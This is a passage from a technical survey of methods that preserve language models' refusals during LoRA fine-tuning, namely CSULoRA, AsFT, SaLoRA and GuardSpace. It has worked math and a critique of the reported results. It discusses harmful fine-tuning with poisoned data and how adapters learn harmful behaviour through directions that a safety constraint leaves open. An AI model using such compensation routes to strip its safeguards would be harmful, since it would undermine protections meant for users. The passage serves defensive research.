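In the earlier example, the four blocks of [[1, 2], [3, 4]] are its four entries, with squared norms of 1, 4, 9 and 16. This gives E_ref = 1 + 0.05 × 30 = 2.5 and penalties of 1.6, 3.6 and 6.4. The corrected update is approximately

[[1, 0.77], [0.65, 0.54]]

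The entry of 4 is now smaller than the entry of 2. The formula has this effect on any block whose squared norm exceeds E_ref, and no penalized block keeps a norm above half the square root of E_ref. If the whole update lies in a single penalized block, the penalty is 20 and only 1/21 of the block remains. The correction is gentle when most of the update already agrees with V and close to a hard projection when none of it does.

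The weighted sum of the blocks can have a higher rank than the original adapter, so the method finally uses a singular value decomposition to find the closest matrix of the original rank and split it into new factors B and A.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues mixed 1,000 unsafe examples with 19,000 harmless ones that taught models to follow precise instructions, such as a required format. They measured this skill with the IFEval benchmark. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct raised its average IFEval score from 73.57% to 82.96%, but also raised its attack success rate from 2.69% to 60.58%. CSULoRA lowered the attack success rate to 1.73% and kept 60% of the IFEval gain, for a score of 79.20%. On Gemma-3-4B, it lowered the attack success rate from 48.85% to 1.35%, and the IFEval score rose slightly, from 84.42% to 85.78%.

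These results are strong, but the study was small, with one random seed and one set of harmful prompts. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues judged responses using a list of refusal patterns, which they acknowledge cannot assess how harmful a response is. They also did not test shrinking the whole update to the same size, so it is unclear how much the division into blocks adds.

### Why the timing matters

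A small example shows what a constraint during training can gain over one that comes afterwards. Suppose an adapter has only two adjustable numbers, x = (x₁, x₂), and its training loss is

L(x) = ½(x − a)ᵀH(x − a), with H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and a = (1, 1)

Training starts at (0, 0), where the loss is 3. Without a constraint, it ends at (1, 1), where the loss is 0. If the second coordinate is the safety direction, the constraint requires x₂ = 0.

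Projecting afterwards sets the second coordinate to zero and leaves the first alone. The result is (1, 0), with

L(1, 0) = ½ × 2 × (−1)² = 1

Training under the constraint keeps x₂ at zero throughout and looks for the best x₁. The loss is then

L(x₁, 0) = (x₁ − 1)² − (x₁ − 1) + 1

which is smallest at x₁ = 1.5, where it equals 0.75. Both results obey the rule, but the second fits the data better because x₁ has grown to make up for the missing x₂.

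The two methods give different results because the off-diagonal entries of H make the best value of one coordinate depend on the other. If these entries were zero, both methods would give (1, 0). If they were −1.9, the starting point would have a loss of 0.1, and projecting after training would again give a loss of 1, ten times the starting loss. Training under the constraint would give 0.0975. Constrained training can't end up worse than the starting point if it finds the best permitted point, because the starting point also satisfies the constraint.

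The general statement follows from the same reasoning. Let S be the set of updates that obey the constraint, P the projection onto S, and ΔW_free the result of training without it. Then

min L(ΔW) over all ΔW in S ≤ L(PΔW_free)

because PΔW_free is itself a member of S, and the minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any one of its members.

This guarantee holds only if both methods impose the same hard constraint and the constrained run reaches the global optimum, which nobody can ensure for a neural network. The inequality also concerns only the training loss, so it does not guarantee better accuracy on new examples. Safe LoRA does not meet the first condition, because it decides which matrices to project only after training. Also, if V is invertible, multiplying an update by C can produce any matrix, so C does not restrict the result to a particular set. CSULoRA and soft penalties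 reduce updates in the unwanted directions without forbidding them, so the inequality does not apply to them either.

A constraint that seems strict may still be violated during training. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, so it can produce a step that violates the constraint even when the gradient obeys it. In a small test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) reports that 69% of the final weight change lay in protected directions, although the method had projected every gradient. Projecting the accumulated change after each step removed that part of the change. However, the loss on unrelated text then rose by 3.28, compared with 0.72 when only the gradient was projected, so enforcing the constraint more strictly did not preserve more of the model's earlier abilities.

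### What learning through the open directions can do

In the example, x₁ moved from 1 to 1.5 to compensate for the constraint. This is harmless if the safety subspace contains everything that matters for refusals, but otherwise the adapter can learn harmful behaviour through the directions still open to it. Suppose the damage to refusals is x₂ + 0.4x₁, so that the open direction also does a little harm. The damage is then 1.4 after free training, 0.4 after late projection, and 0.6 after training under the constraint. The constrained adapter is better at the task than the projected one, but less safe.

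Poisoned data makes the problem worse because the training loss includes the harmful examples. If all the data is harmful, the inequality means that ideal constrained training fits the harmful examples at least as well as the projected adapter. With mixed data, the inequality applies to the combined loss and does not determine which part of it improves. Projecting the adapter after training avoids this because the optimiser runs without the constraint and so cannot adjust the weights to work around it.

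Lee and colleagues observed such compensation under a simpler hard constraint. They froze the layers that seemed responsible for refusals and fine-tuned only the rest. After training on 100 harmful examples, all six models still lost nearly all their refusals, and the damage had moved to the layers that remained trainable. In Llama-3.1-8B, freezing more layers made the total update smaller but the changes in each trainable matrix larger. The freeze did reduce unsafe responses according to a second judge, which rated harmfulness instead of counting refusals.

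The freeze worked much better when harmful data was scarce. With five harmful examples among 100, the frozen Llama-3.1-8B still learned its task and refused 74% to 92% of harmful prompts, compared with at most 10% without the freeze. With 15 harmful examples, it refused only 8% to 14%. Compensation seems to depend on how strongly the data pushes the model towards harm, which suggests that a training-time constraint suits accidental contamination better than a determined attack. These thresholds may not carry over to subspace methods, because freezing whole layers is cruder than restricting directions within each layer.

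Compensation can also be what a designer wants. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, studied models that answer questions about videos. Ordinary fine-tuning taught these models to guess many answers from the wording of the question alone. Shin and colleagues found the input directions that text occupies and projected the adapter away from them after every optimiser step. Accuracy on the training task rose nearly as much as with ordinary fine-tuning, but the ability to answer without the video grew far less, so the models had learned the task in another way. Shin and colleagues note that their constraint does not determine where the displaced learning goes and that part of the shortcut may lie outside the subspace they estimated, and both points apply equally to refusals.

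Late projection has a different weakness, since it removes whatever the adapter stored in the discarded directions and gives the rest no chance to adjust. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting loss of accuracy for Safe LoRA on harmless tasks with checkable answers. They compared the most accurate version of each method. On a set of science questions, projection lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 74.07% to 69.93%. On GSM8K, accuracy fell only from 68.46% to 67.78%, and the rate of harmful responses fell from 6.93% to 3.18%. Choosing the safest version instead lowered the rate of harmful responses to 2.50%, but accuracy dropped to 49.73%.

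Projection did not always trade accuracy for safety. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B became both more accurate and safer after projection, while on the science questions Qwen3-8B became less accurate and less safe. An adapter can learn details of its training examples that do not help with new ones, and removing those details may improve accuracy even though the training loss rises.

Bao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Calibration of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found this kind of improvement in models fully fine-tuned on mathematics, without adapters. After training, they removed the part of each update that acts on the strongest input directions of the original weights. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised average accuracy in mathematics by 2.85 points and average scores on other tasks by 2.26 points. Projecting after training therefore need not damage what a model has learned, but Bao and colleagues measured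 mathematics and general ability, and refusals may respond differently.

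## Penalising departures from the alignment direction: AsFT

AsFT (Anchoring Safety in Fine-Tuning) applies Safe LoRA's idea while the adapter is training. It adds a penalty to the training loss when the update departs from V, whereas Safe LoRA projects the finished update. Yang and colleagues first posted the method in June 2025 and presented it at the AAAI conference in January 2026. The conference listed it online as SECURE, but the published paper kept the name AsFT.

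AsFT clearly lowers harmful scores compared with ordinary fine-tuning. It is less clear whether using V causes the reduction, because a penalty that only kept the update small might work just as well.

### How the penalty works

For each adapted weight matrix, Yang and colleagues split the update into a part along the alignment direction and a part orthogonal to it:

ΔW = CΔW + (I − C)ΔW

Here C is the projector built from V, or in practice its fast substitute. The training loss becomes

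L = L_task + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²

where L_task is the ordinary loss on the developer's examples and λ sets the cost of departing from the alignment direction. With λ = 0, this is ordinary fine-tuning. The method needs no safety examples.

If C is a true projector P, the gradient of the penalty with respect to ΔW is 2λ(I − P)ΔW. This is zero at the start of training, when the adapter is zero, and grows in proportion to the part of ΔW orthogonal to the permitted direction. The penalty therefore has little effect on the first steps and a stronger effect as the update moves further from that direction.

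The earlier example with two adjustable numbers shows what λ does. Free training ended at (1, 1), and training under the hard constraint x₂ = 0 ended at (1.5, 0). Let x₂ now be the part of the update orthogonal to V, and add λx₂² to the loss. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

x₂ = 1.5 / (1.5 + 2λ) and x₁ = 1.5 − x₂/2

With λ = 1 the result is about (1.29, 0.43), and with λ = 10 it is about (1.47, 0.07). As λ increases, the result gets closer to the hard constraint but never reaches it.

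In a workshop version of the paper, Yang and colleagues describe the penalty as a Lagrangian relaxation of the problem of minimising L_task while keeping ‖(I − C)ΔW‖² below some limit ε. The relaxation replaces the limit with a penalty weight, λ. A developer who sets λ doesn't know in advance how large the orthogonal part will be, so AsFT does not guarantee any particular limit.

In the main experiments, Yang and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on two attention matrices in each layer for 10 epochs, with λ = 1, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of eight examples. The default training set had 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, and the default model was Llama-2-7B-Chat. The penalty adds little overhead; even in full fine-tuning, it increased training time by 7.5% and memory use by about 8%.

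They also varied λ on AG News (identifying the topic of a news article), GSM8K (solving mathematics problems) and SST-2 (judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive). Each cell gives the harmful score, then the task accuracy.

| λ | AG News | GSM8K | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.6%, 84.3% | 56%, 26% | 48%, 94.5% |
| 0.1 | 7.2%, 83.9% | 13.5%, 24.8% | 9.2%, 93.8% |
| 1 | 4.0%, 84.3% | 3.2%, 23.8% | 6.0%, 93.3% |
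| 10 | 1.2%, 81.9% | 1.2%, 18.6% | 2.4%, 91.4% |
| 100 | 0.8%, 74.5% | 0.4%, 15.6% | 1.2%, 89.5% |

Yang and colleagues recommend a λ between 0.1 and 10, but λ = 10 reduced the model's accuracy on GSM8K by more than a quarter.

The GSM8K column also conflicts with the paper's main results, which report a harmful score of 14.4% at λ = 1 instead of 3.2%. The main results also show higher accuracy for AsFT (26.0%) than for ordinary fine-tuning (23.8%), while the column shows the reverse. It is therefore unclear whether AsFT slightly raised or lowered accuracy on this task. On all three tasks, though, harmfulness falls steeply at small values of λ, and accuracy falls at larger values.

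### The evidence for a narrow safety basin

AsFT was motivated by earlier work on how far a model's weights can move before it stops refusing. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights θ of an aligned model along random directions d and measured the attack success rate at θ + αd for different values of α. They scaled each layer's part of d to have the same Frobenius norm as that layer's weights, so α = 0.1 means a change one tenth as large as the weights.

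Peng and colleagues tested four chat models on 80 harmful prompts, counting responses without refusal phrases as successful attacks. Each model kept refusing when the random change to its weights was small, but beyond a certain distance the attack success rate rose in nearly a single step. They called the safe region around the original weights the safety basin. Fully fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful examples moved it out of the basin and raised its attack success rate on a set of 520 prompts from 0.2% to 95.4%. When they added 100 safe examples to the training data, the model stayed inside the basin and kept refusing.

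*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar robustness in Qwen2.5-7B. The model kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 with random noise of standard deviation 0.003 added to its weights.

Yang and colleagues repeated the landscape measurements along V and a harmful direction instead of random directions. The harmful direction was the change in the weights after fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples. For each direction, they recorded the largest |α| at which the model still met a safety threshold.

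| Model | Tolerated along V | Tolerated along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The safe region is thus long in one direction and short in the other, a shape Yang and colleagues call a narrow safety basin. The difference in length is large and appears in three model families, but it is weaker evidence about V than it looks. Training on harmful answers finds a direction that removes refusals efficiently, so we would expect a model to tolerate little movement along it, whatever direction it is compared with.

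A better test of V would compare it with directions not selected for harm, such as random ones or the updates from harmless tasks, but the measurements of tolerated distance include neither. Peng and colleagues' sample responses suggest that random directions would do quite well. At α = 0.25 along a random direction, Llama-2-7B-chat still refused to write a tutorial on creating computer viruses, although it complied at α = −0.25. This is only one prompt, but 0.25 is almost twice the tolerated distance that Yang and colleagues measured along V for the same model. The alignment direction may be no safer than a random one in this model.

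Using |α| also does not distinguish moving forwards along V from moving backwards, towards the base model, and AsFT's penalty treats both movements the same. Peng and colleagues measured safety along the line between Llama-2-7B and its chat version, and found that refusals held up near the chat model but the attack success rate was much higher at the base end.

### Why being orthogonal to V does not make a direction harmful

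A developer usually can't know in advance which directions harmful data will push the weights in, so Yang and colleagues use all directions orthogonal to V as a proxy. To support this choice, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on between 10 and 500 examples from each of four harmful datasets and measured the cosine similarity between each update and V. The average was 6.3 × 10⁻⁴, which is very close to perpendicular.

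In a space with millions of dimensions, however, nearly all pairs of unrelated directions are close to perpendicular. The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one in n dimensions is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n. Its average absolute value is therefore

√(2/(πn))

which Peng and colleagues use to justify treating their own random directions as orthogonal. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has n = 16,777,216, so the chance value is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. The harmful updates had a cosine about three times as large. If Yang and colleagues calculated it over several matrices at once, the chance value would be lower still. The measurement therefore does not show that harmful training avoids V. If anything, the harmful updates are slightly less orthogonal to V than random directions would be.

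Yang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because they measured a much higher cosine for random directions, about 8.5 × 10⁻³. They took the gap between this and the harmful figure as a sign that V encodes real safety features. But 8.5 × 10⁻³ is more than 40 times the chance value for one matrix. Random vectors would be expected to have that cosine only if they had about 8,800 entries.

The spread of the random figures is also oddly small. The absolute cosines of individual random directions should have a standard deviation of about three quarters of their mean, but the reported variation is only about 0.3% of the mean. Averaging many cosines over shorter pieces of the matrices, such as single rows, could explain both the high value and the small spread. Whatever the cause, the reported value cannot be used as the chance level for whole matrices.

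Even if the cosine between V and the harmful direction were exactly zero, that would not justify using every direction orthogonal to V as a stand-in for the harmful one. Suppose V points straight up in a room and the harmful direction is an arrow on the floor pointing towards the door. Every other arrow on the floor is also orthogonal to V, and we can't conclude that they are harmful because one of them is.

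The safety basin shows that most other directions orthogonal to V are fairly harmless. On average, a random direction in one of these matrices has only 1/n of its squared norm along V, or about 6 parts in 100 million. The random perturbations that Peng and colleagues tested were therefore almost entirely orthogonal to V, yet the models kept refusing throughout the basin. Orthogonality to V therefore cannot explain why the harmful direction is harmful.

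The harmful directions may also differ from anything an adapter could learn. Yang and colleagues found that their effective rank, the sum of a matrix's singular values divided by the largest one, averaged about 179. A rank-8 matrix cannot have an effective rank above 8, so these directions probably came from full fine-tuning, whereas most tests of AsFT used rank-8 adapters.

### A penalty on direction or on size

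If the alignment subspace is a single flattened direction in each layer, AsFT's penalty is almost the same as a penalty on the size of the update. Let P project onto that direction, and let cos be the cosine between ΔW and V. By Pythagoras's theorem,

‖(I − P)ΔW‖² = ‖ΔW‖² − ‖PΔW‖² = (1 − cos²)‖ΔW‖²

For a cosine of 6.3 × 10⁻⁴, cos² is about 4 × 10⁻⁷, so the penalty is 99.99996% of λ‖ΔW‖². This would discourage any movement away from the original weights.

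The penalty is unselective, since it would also apply to noise that left Qwen2.5-7B's refusals almost intact. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, this noise, with a standard deviation of 0.003, has a squared norm of about 151. With λ = 1, the penalty would therefore add about 151 to the loss for that matrix alone.

The fast substitute for the projector probably leads to much the same result, because the entries of V are small. For a square V, the average eigenvalue of C equals the root mean square of the entries of V. If a typical entry is 0.01, I − C reduces an update by only about 1% along an average direction. The reduction is larger along the strongest directions of V, so the penalty can still favour them somewhat.

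Limiting size could protect refusals without any information about safety. Suppose a model learns its task along one direction, x_task, and a harmful habit along another, x_harm. If 10% of the data is harmful, a simple version of the loss is

0.9 × ½(x_task − 1)² + 0.1 × ½(x_harm − 1)² + λ(x_task² + x_harm²)

The minimum is at

x_task = 0.9 / (0.9 + 2λ) and x_harm = 0.1 / (0.1 + 2λ)

With λ = 0.05, the model learns 90% of the task but only 50% of the harmful habit. The penalty applies equally to both directions, but there are fewer harmful examples, so they counteract it less. If half the data were harmful, the model would learn 83% of each. The stronger effect on the harmful habit resembles the λ sweep, where a small penalty removed most of the harm before accuracy fell much.

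Results on the learning rate also suggest that the size of an update affects safety. *DataRx* (2026) reports that raising the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴, which usually moves the weights further, made fine-tuning substantially more harmful to safety in all three models tested, though it generally improved task accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that AsFT kept harmful scores low over a wider range of learning rates than two defences that add special safety examples to the training data. They present this as a strength of the method, and it does help users, but a size penalty would probably have the same advantage because it restrains large updates in any direction.

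Yang and colleagues' main evidence that the direction of the penalty matters is an ablation that reverses it. They penalized movement along V instead of movement orthogonal to it, using λ‖CΔW‖². The harmful score stayed high at every value of λ, so restricting the wrong part of the update does not seem to help.

But we would expect the same result if direction did not matter. If V is one direction per layer, the reversed penalty is only about 4 × 10⁻⁷ times the size penalty, so it would need a λ of about 2.5 million to match the ordinary penalty at λ = 1. At normal values of λ, the reversed version is almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning, so the harmful score would stay high whether or not V had anything to do with safety.

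Training with L_task + λ‖ΔW‖² and comparing harmful scores at the same task accuracy could separate the two explanations. Another option is to replace V with a random matrix of the same size. Yang and colleagues report neither control. The README for their code, posted on GitHub by Ramyyang, lists AsFT runs for four datasets and nine data mixes, but no run with a plain size penalty.

The closest comparison in the paper is with Lisa, an earlier defence that includes a term to limit how far the weights drift. On AG News, the version of Lisa that starts from the chat model had a harmful score of 16.8%, compared with 4.0% for AsFT. But Lisa also trains on separate safety data, and its drift term has its own strength setting, so the comparison can't show how a size penalty of matching strength would perform.

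The best defence of AsFT is that C may cover many directions instead of one. If much of the update lies along the strong directions of V, the reversed penalty would substantially restrict the update, and its failure to reduce harm would be evidence that direction matters. The sizes of CΔW and (I − C)ΔW during training would show how much of the update lies along those directions. Task accuracy in the reversed runs would also help. If accuracy fell at large λ while the harmful score stayed high, the reversed penalty must have restricted learning without protecting refusals.

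Lee and colleagues' test of Safe LoRA also provides some indirect support, since projecting with V did better than shrinking alone. V may therefore contribute something in AsFT too, but the published experiments do not show how much.

### The variant without a base model

Yang and colleagues also tested a variant of AsFT for developers who have only the aligned model. It uses harmful data to find harmful directions, then guides fine-tuning towards the orthogonal complement of those directions. In the notation used above, the penalty would be

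λ‖P_harm ΔW‖²

where P_harm projects onto the harmful directions. This reverses the rule. Standard AsFT is a soft inside constraint, while the variant is a soft outside constraint that suppresses only the harmful directions and leaves the rest free.

Yang and colleagues tested the variant on AG News with 10% harmful data and between 500 and 2,500 training examples. The average harmful score was 14.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, 9.0% with the variant and 3.2% with standard AsFT, so the variant reduced the score about half as much as standard AsFT did. Average accuracy was about 84% for all three. The variant became less effective as the share of harmful data grew. With 1,000 examples, its harmful score rose from 9.6% at 10% harmful data to 26.0% at 20%.

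This is probably the best evidence in the paper that direction matters. A penalty on a few harmful directions is not close to a size penalty unless most of the update lies along them, yet it still lowered the harmful score. But this result supports restricting directions that harmful training has revealed, which is different from anchoring the update to V. The variant may have done worse than standard AsFT because its set of harmful directions was incomplete, or because much of standard AsFT's advantage comes from limiting the whole update.

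The contrast is sharper when Safe LoRA replaces the base model with a chat model fine-tuned on harmful examples. The V that Hsu and colleagues computed from this model is the same kind of difference that Yang and colleagues use as a harmful direction, except for its sign, which doesn't affect a projector. Safe LoRA keeps the update inside the subspace built from this difference, whereas the AsFT variant pushes the update out, and both lowered harmfulness. The two results are compatible if this version of Safe LoRA works mainly by shrinking the update, since the choice of subspace would then matter much less.

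## Adapters with frozen safety components: SaLoRA and GuardSpace

The AsFT variant for developers without a base model takes its directions from harmful data and uses a soft penalty to discourage movement along them. SaLoRA and GuardSpace apply a similar idea as a hard constraint. Both run the aligned model on a few hundred harmful prompts, record its activations (the vectors that pass through each layer) and compute a subspace from them. Neither uses the aligned-minus-base difference V, so a developer needs the aligned checkpoint but not the base model. The developer must also supply the harmful prompts, which Safe LoRA and standard AsFT do not require.

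SaLoRA and GuardSpace each place a fixed matrix beside the trainable adapter. SaLoRA's matrix filters what the adapter adds to the layer's output, while GuardSpace's filters the adapter's input. This difference determines what each method can guarantee, and probably also how well it works when the training data is harmful.

### Why SaLoRA protects features

Li and colleagues, who presented SaLoRA at ICLR 2025, first examined what ordinary adapters change inside a model. They trained a linear probe at each layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat to distinguish harmful prompts with safe answers from benign prompts. When they applied the same probes to models fine-tuned with ordinary adapters, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points at every layer. Accuracy stayed close to the original after fine-tuning with SaLoRA at ranks 16, 32 and 64.

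Li and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning alters the features that trigger a refusal. Cao and colleagues, however, found that their probes still separated harmful from harmless requests at the last word of the request. The two results may be compatible, because Li and colleagues' features also cover the answer, and Cao and colleagues found a weaker separation just before the answer begins.

A fixed probe can also fail when the model still separates harmful prompts from benign ones. Suppose harmful prompts score 7, benign prompts score 3, and the probe's threshold is 5. If fine-tuning adds 3 to every score, they become 10 and 6. The probe now labels both kinds as harmful, although they are still 4 apart. Retraining the probe on the fine-tuned model would show whether this had happened. The shift could still damage the model's behavior, because the later layers process these features with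 largely unchanged weights and may fail for the same reason as the probe.

Li and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why harmless data disturbs safety features. Let W_S be the part of a layer's weights that responds most to harmful prompts, X the layer's inputs on harmless training data, and D the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the update is then DXᵀ. They assume that harmless inputs activate W_S too, so that ‖W_S X‖_F is above some value γ, and derive

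‖W_S(DXᵀ)ᵀ‖_F > γ σ_min(D)

where σ_min is the smallest singular value. If the right side is positive, the gradient overlaps with W_S, and training will disturb it.

The argument has two weaknesses. When the data contains more tokens than the layer has outputs, the proof works only if σ_min is taken to be zero, which makes the bound trivial. The argument also describes overlap on the input side, where W_S and the gradient respond to the same inputs. SaLoRA constrains the output side, so the argument supports a method like GuardSpace more directly than it supports SaLoRA.

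### How SaLoRA keeps output directions fixed

SaLoRA prepares each adapted layer as follows:

1. Run the aligned model on about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers, record the layer's inputs X_h, and compute its outputs WX_h.
2. Take the singular value decomposition of WX_h and make the top 32 left singular vectors, which are directions in the output space, the columns of U.
3. Place the fixed matrix C = I − UUᵀ after the adapter. (This C is unrelated to the one in Safe LoRA and AsFT.)
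4. Use examples of the new task to choose starting values A₀ and B₀ for the adapter.
5. Subtract CB₀A₀ from the frozen weights, so that training starts from the original model.
6. Train A and B, and leave everything else fixed.

The prompts make up 70% of AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions. Li and colleagues wanted the adapter's output to be orthogonal to WX_h. Since they could not control A and B during training, they looked for a C that makes CᵀWX_h as small as possible. To keep the adapter useful, they limited C to removing a fixed number of directions. Among all choices of 32 directions, removing the top singular vectors of WX_h leaves the smallest remainder.

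During training, the layer computes

h = (W − CB₀A₀)x + CBAx

At the start, A = A₀ and B = B₀, so the two adapter terms cancel and h = Wx. Later, the net change to the weights is

ΔW = CBA − CB₀A₀ = C(BA − B₀A₀)

Since UᵀC = 0, UᵀΔW is exactly zero as well, so subtracting the starting product does not weaken the guarantee.

For example, if a layer has two outputs and the first is protected, C = [[0, 0], [0, 1]]. If the starting product B₀A₀ is [[1, 1], [1, 1]] and the trained product BA is [[2, 3], [4, 5]], their difference is [[1, 2], [3, 4]], and the net change is [[0, 0], [3, 4]]. Training changed the first row of the adapter product, but C removes that change, so it doesn't affect the protected output.

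SaLoRA also avoids the problem with Adam described earlier. It applies C to the adapter's output, so no sequence of optimiser steps can produce a change along U.

### Why SaLoRA needs a special starting point

In a layer with 4,096 outputs, 32 protected directions are 0.78% of the total. If they were random, removing them should barely affect what the adapter can learn. But when Li and colleagues replaced their task-based starting values with the usual ones, SaLoRA did worse than an ordinary adapter on commonsense reasoning. They suggest that C interferes with the gradient and makes training converge badly. This implies that the protected directions matter far more to the task than 32 random directions would.

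The special starting values combine two decompositions. Let X_t be the layer's inputs on task examples, and let the columns of U_t be the top 32 left singular vectors of WX_t. Let W_r be the best rank-r approximation of W, which keeps only its r strongest components. The adapter then starts with

B₀A₀ = U_tU_tᵀW_r

SaLoRA initializes its adapter with the strongest components of the original weights, restricted to the output directions that the task uses most. Li and colleagues split the singular values evenly between the adapter's initial factors, A₀ and B₀, because factors of very different sizes would receive unbalanced gradients.

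Much of SaLoRA's task accuracy probably comes from this starting point. PiSSA, an adapter with no safety component, also starts from the strongest components of W. Average accuracy on eight commonsense tasks with Llama-2-7B-Chat was as follows:

| Adapter | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2% | 60.5% | 62.8% |
| PiSSA | 61.2% | 61.9% | 65.9% |
| SaLoRA | 62.9% | 62.3% | 65.7% |

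PiSSA and SaLoRA improve on the ordinary adapter by similar amounts. The gain should therefore not be credited to the safety matrix, especially since SaLoRA without its special initialization did worse than the ordinary adapter.

The number of protected directions has a small effect on safety. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the harmful rate on AdvBench was 4% with 16 directions, 3% to 4% with 32, and 1% with 64, compared with 23% for an ordinary adapter. Changing the number of task directions in U_t made almost no difference. Li and colleagues describe SaLoRA as robust to these settings, but they do not report task accuracy for them, so it is unclear whether protecting more directions reduces accuracy.

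SaLoRA adds little computation. Preparing a rank-32 adapter took about seven minutes on one A100 GPU. One pass over Alpaca then took 2.98 hours, compared with 2.95 for an ordinary adapter with the same 16.8 million trainable parameters. For a square layer, C is as large as W, but a program can avoid storing it by computing CB as B − U(UᵀB).

After training, the developer can multiply C into B and discard C. Storage still doubles, because the developer must keep the starting product CB₀A₀ as well as the trained one. The net change combines both products, so it can have twice the adapter's rank. The adapter files are small compared with the model, so the extra storage matters little.

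SaLoRA's results may be harder to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues tried SaLoRA while testing GuardSpace but left it out of their comparison because it did worse than every other defence in their set-up. The SaLoRA paper may cause confusion about which initialisation to use. It presents a simpler one, B₀ = U_t and A₀ = U_tᵀW, and explains why the balanced version is better, but its summary of the training procedure refers back to the simpler one. The set-up could also explain the poor result. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested defences under uniform conditions and found that their effectiveness depended jointly on the model's architecture and its state of alignment.

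### How GuardSpace chooses the weights to train

GuardSpace, which Zhang and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, also starts with a non-zero adapter. It computes the starting values from harmful prompts instead of task examples, to give the adapter the parts of W that the model uses least on those prompts.

An ordinary singular value decomposition of W cannot find these parts, because it ranks components by the size of the weights and ignores how often the model uses them. GuardSpace first multiplies W by a matrix that describes the layer's inputs. If the columns of X are the inputs recorded on harmful prompts, this matrix is

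G = XXᵀ

Its entries are large for input directions that are strongly active on those prompts. Zhang and colleagues call G the covariance matrix, although they do not subtract the mean. They then decompose the product:

WG = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

with the singular values σ in descending order. Multiplying each term by G⁻¹ on the right turns the sum back into W:

W = σ₁u₁(v₁ᵀG⁻¹) + σ₂u₂(v₂ᵀG⁻¹) + …

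The sum is still equal to W, but its components now appear in order of their effect on harmful prompts.

Suppose, for instance, that

W = [[1, 0], [0, 5]] and G = [[100, 0], [0, 1]]

An ordinary decomposition of W would rank the second component first because its weight, 5, is larger. GuardSpace instead decomposes the product WG, which is [[100, 0], [0, 5]], so it ranks the first component higher. The first component has a small weight, but harmful prompts activate its input much more strongly.

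GuardSpace freezes the high-ranking components, which Zhang and colleagues call safety-relevant, and builds the adapter from the 128 with the smallest singular values. In the example with one trainable component, the adapter would start with the weight of 5. Each factor receives the square root of the singular values, so

B₀ = U_last√Σ_last and A₀ = √Σ_last(VᵀG⁻¹)_last

where "last" selects the bottom 128 components. If G has no inverse, the method adds a small positive number to its diagonal and repeats this until the inverse is accurate enough.

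To check the ranking, Zhang and colleagues removed up to 1,024 of the lowest-ranked components, without any fine-tuning, and measured the attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions. The rate stayed between 1.82% and 5.15%, whereas with an ordinary decomposition it rose sharply when they removed many components. The aligned model evidently does not need these low-ranking components to refuse. Training them can still be unsafe, because an adapter can give them new values that produce harmful behaviour.

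### How GuardSpace blocks changes on harmful prompts

The second part of GuardSpace is a projector on the adapter's input. The method decomposes G into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how active it is on the recorded prompts. If the columns of Q₀ are the directions whose eigenvalue is zero, the projector is

P = Q₀Q₀ᵀ

A direction e with eigenvalue zero satisfies eᵀXXᵀ = 0. Multiplying by e on the right gives eᵀXXᵀe = ‖Xᵀe‖² = 0, so e is perpendicular to every recorded input. Therefore, PX = 0.

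As in SaLoRA, the frozen weights absorb the adapter's starting value. The layer computes

h = (W − B₀A₀P)x + BAPx

and the net change is

ΔW = (BA − B₀A₀)P

PX = 0 implies ΔWX = 0, so the adapter cannot change the layer's outputs on the recorded inputs.

By default, GuardSpace builds P from 520 prompts, whose tokens could easily span every input dimension of a layer. Under the exact constraint, P would then be the zero matrix and the adapter could not learn. But fine-tuning with GuardSpace raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy on GSM8K from 13% to 28%, so P cannot be zero in every layer.

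The likely explanation is that GuardSpace counts small eigenvalues as zero. Zhang and colleagues define P with eigenvalues of exactly zero, but their overview diagram labels them "≈ 0". In the example above, G has eigenvalues of 100 and 1. The exact rule would give P = 0, but counting the 1 as zero gives P = [[0, 0], [0, 1]]. With BA − B₀A₀ = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], the net change is then [[0, 2], [0, 4]]. If the recorded inputs were (10, 0) and (0, 1), the output would stay the same for the first but change by (2, 4) for the second.

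The cut-off therefore controls the trade-off between safety and learning, much as λ does in AsFT. A high cut-off gives the adapter more room but allows larger changes on the recorded prompts. The paper gives no value for the cut-off, so a developer cannot tell from the formulas how strict the constraint is.

The source of the default prompts is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues name RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that can lead models to write toxic continuations. But their citation and download link are for SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests.

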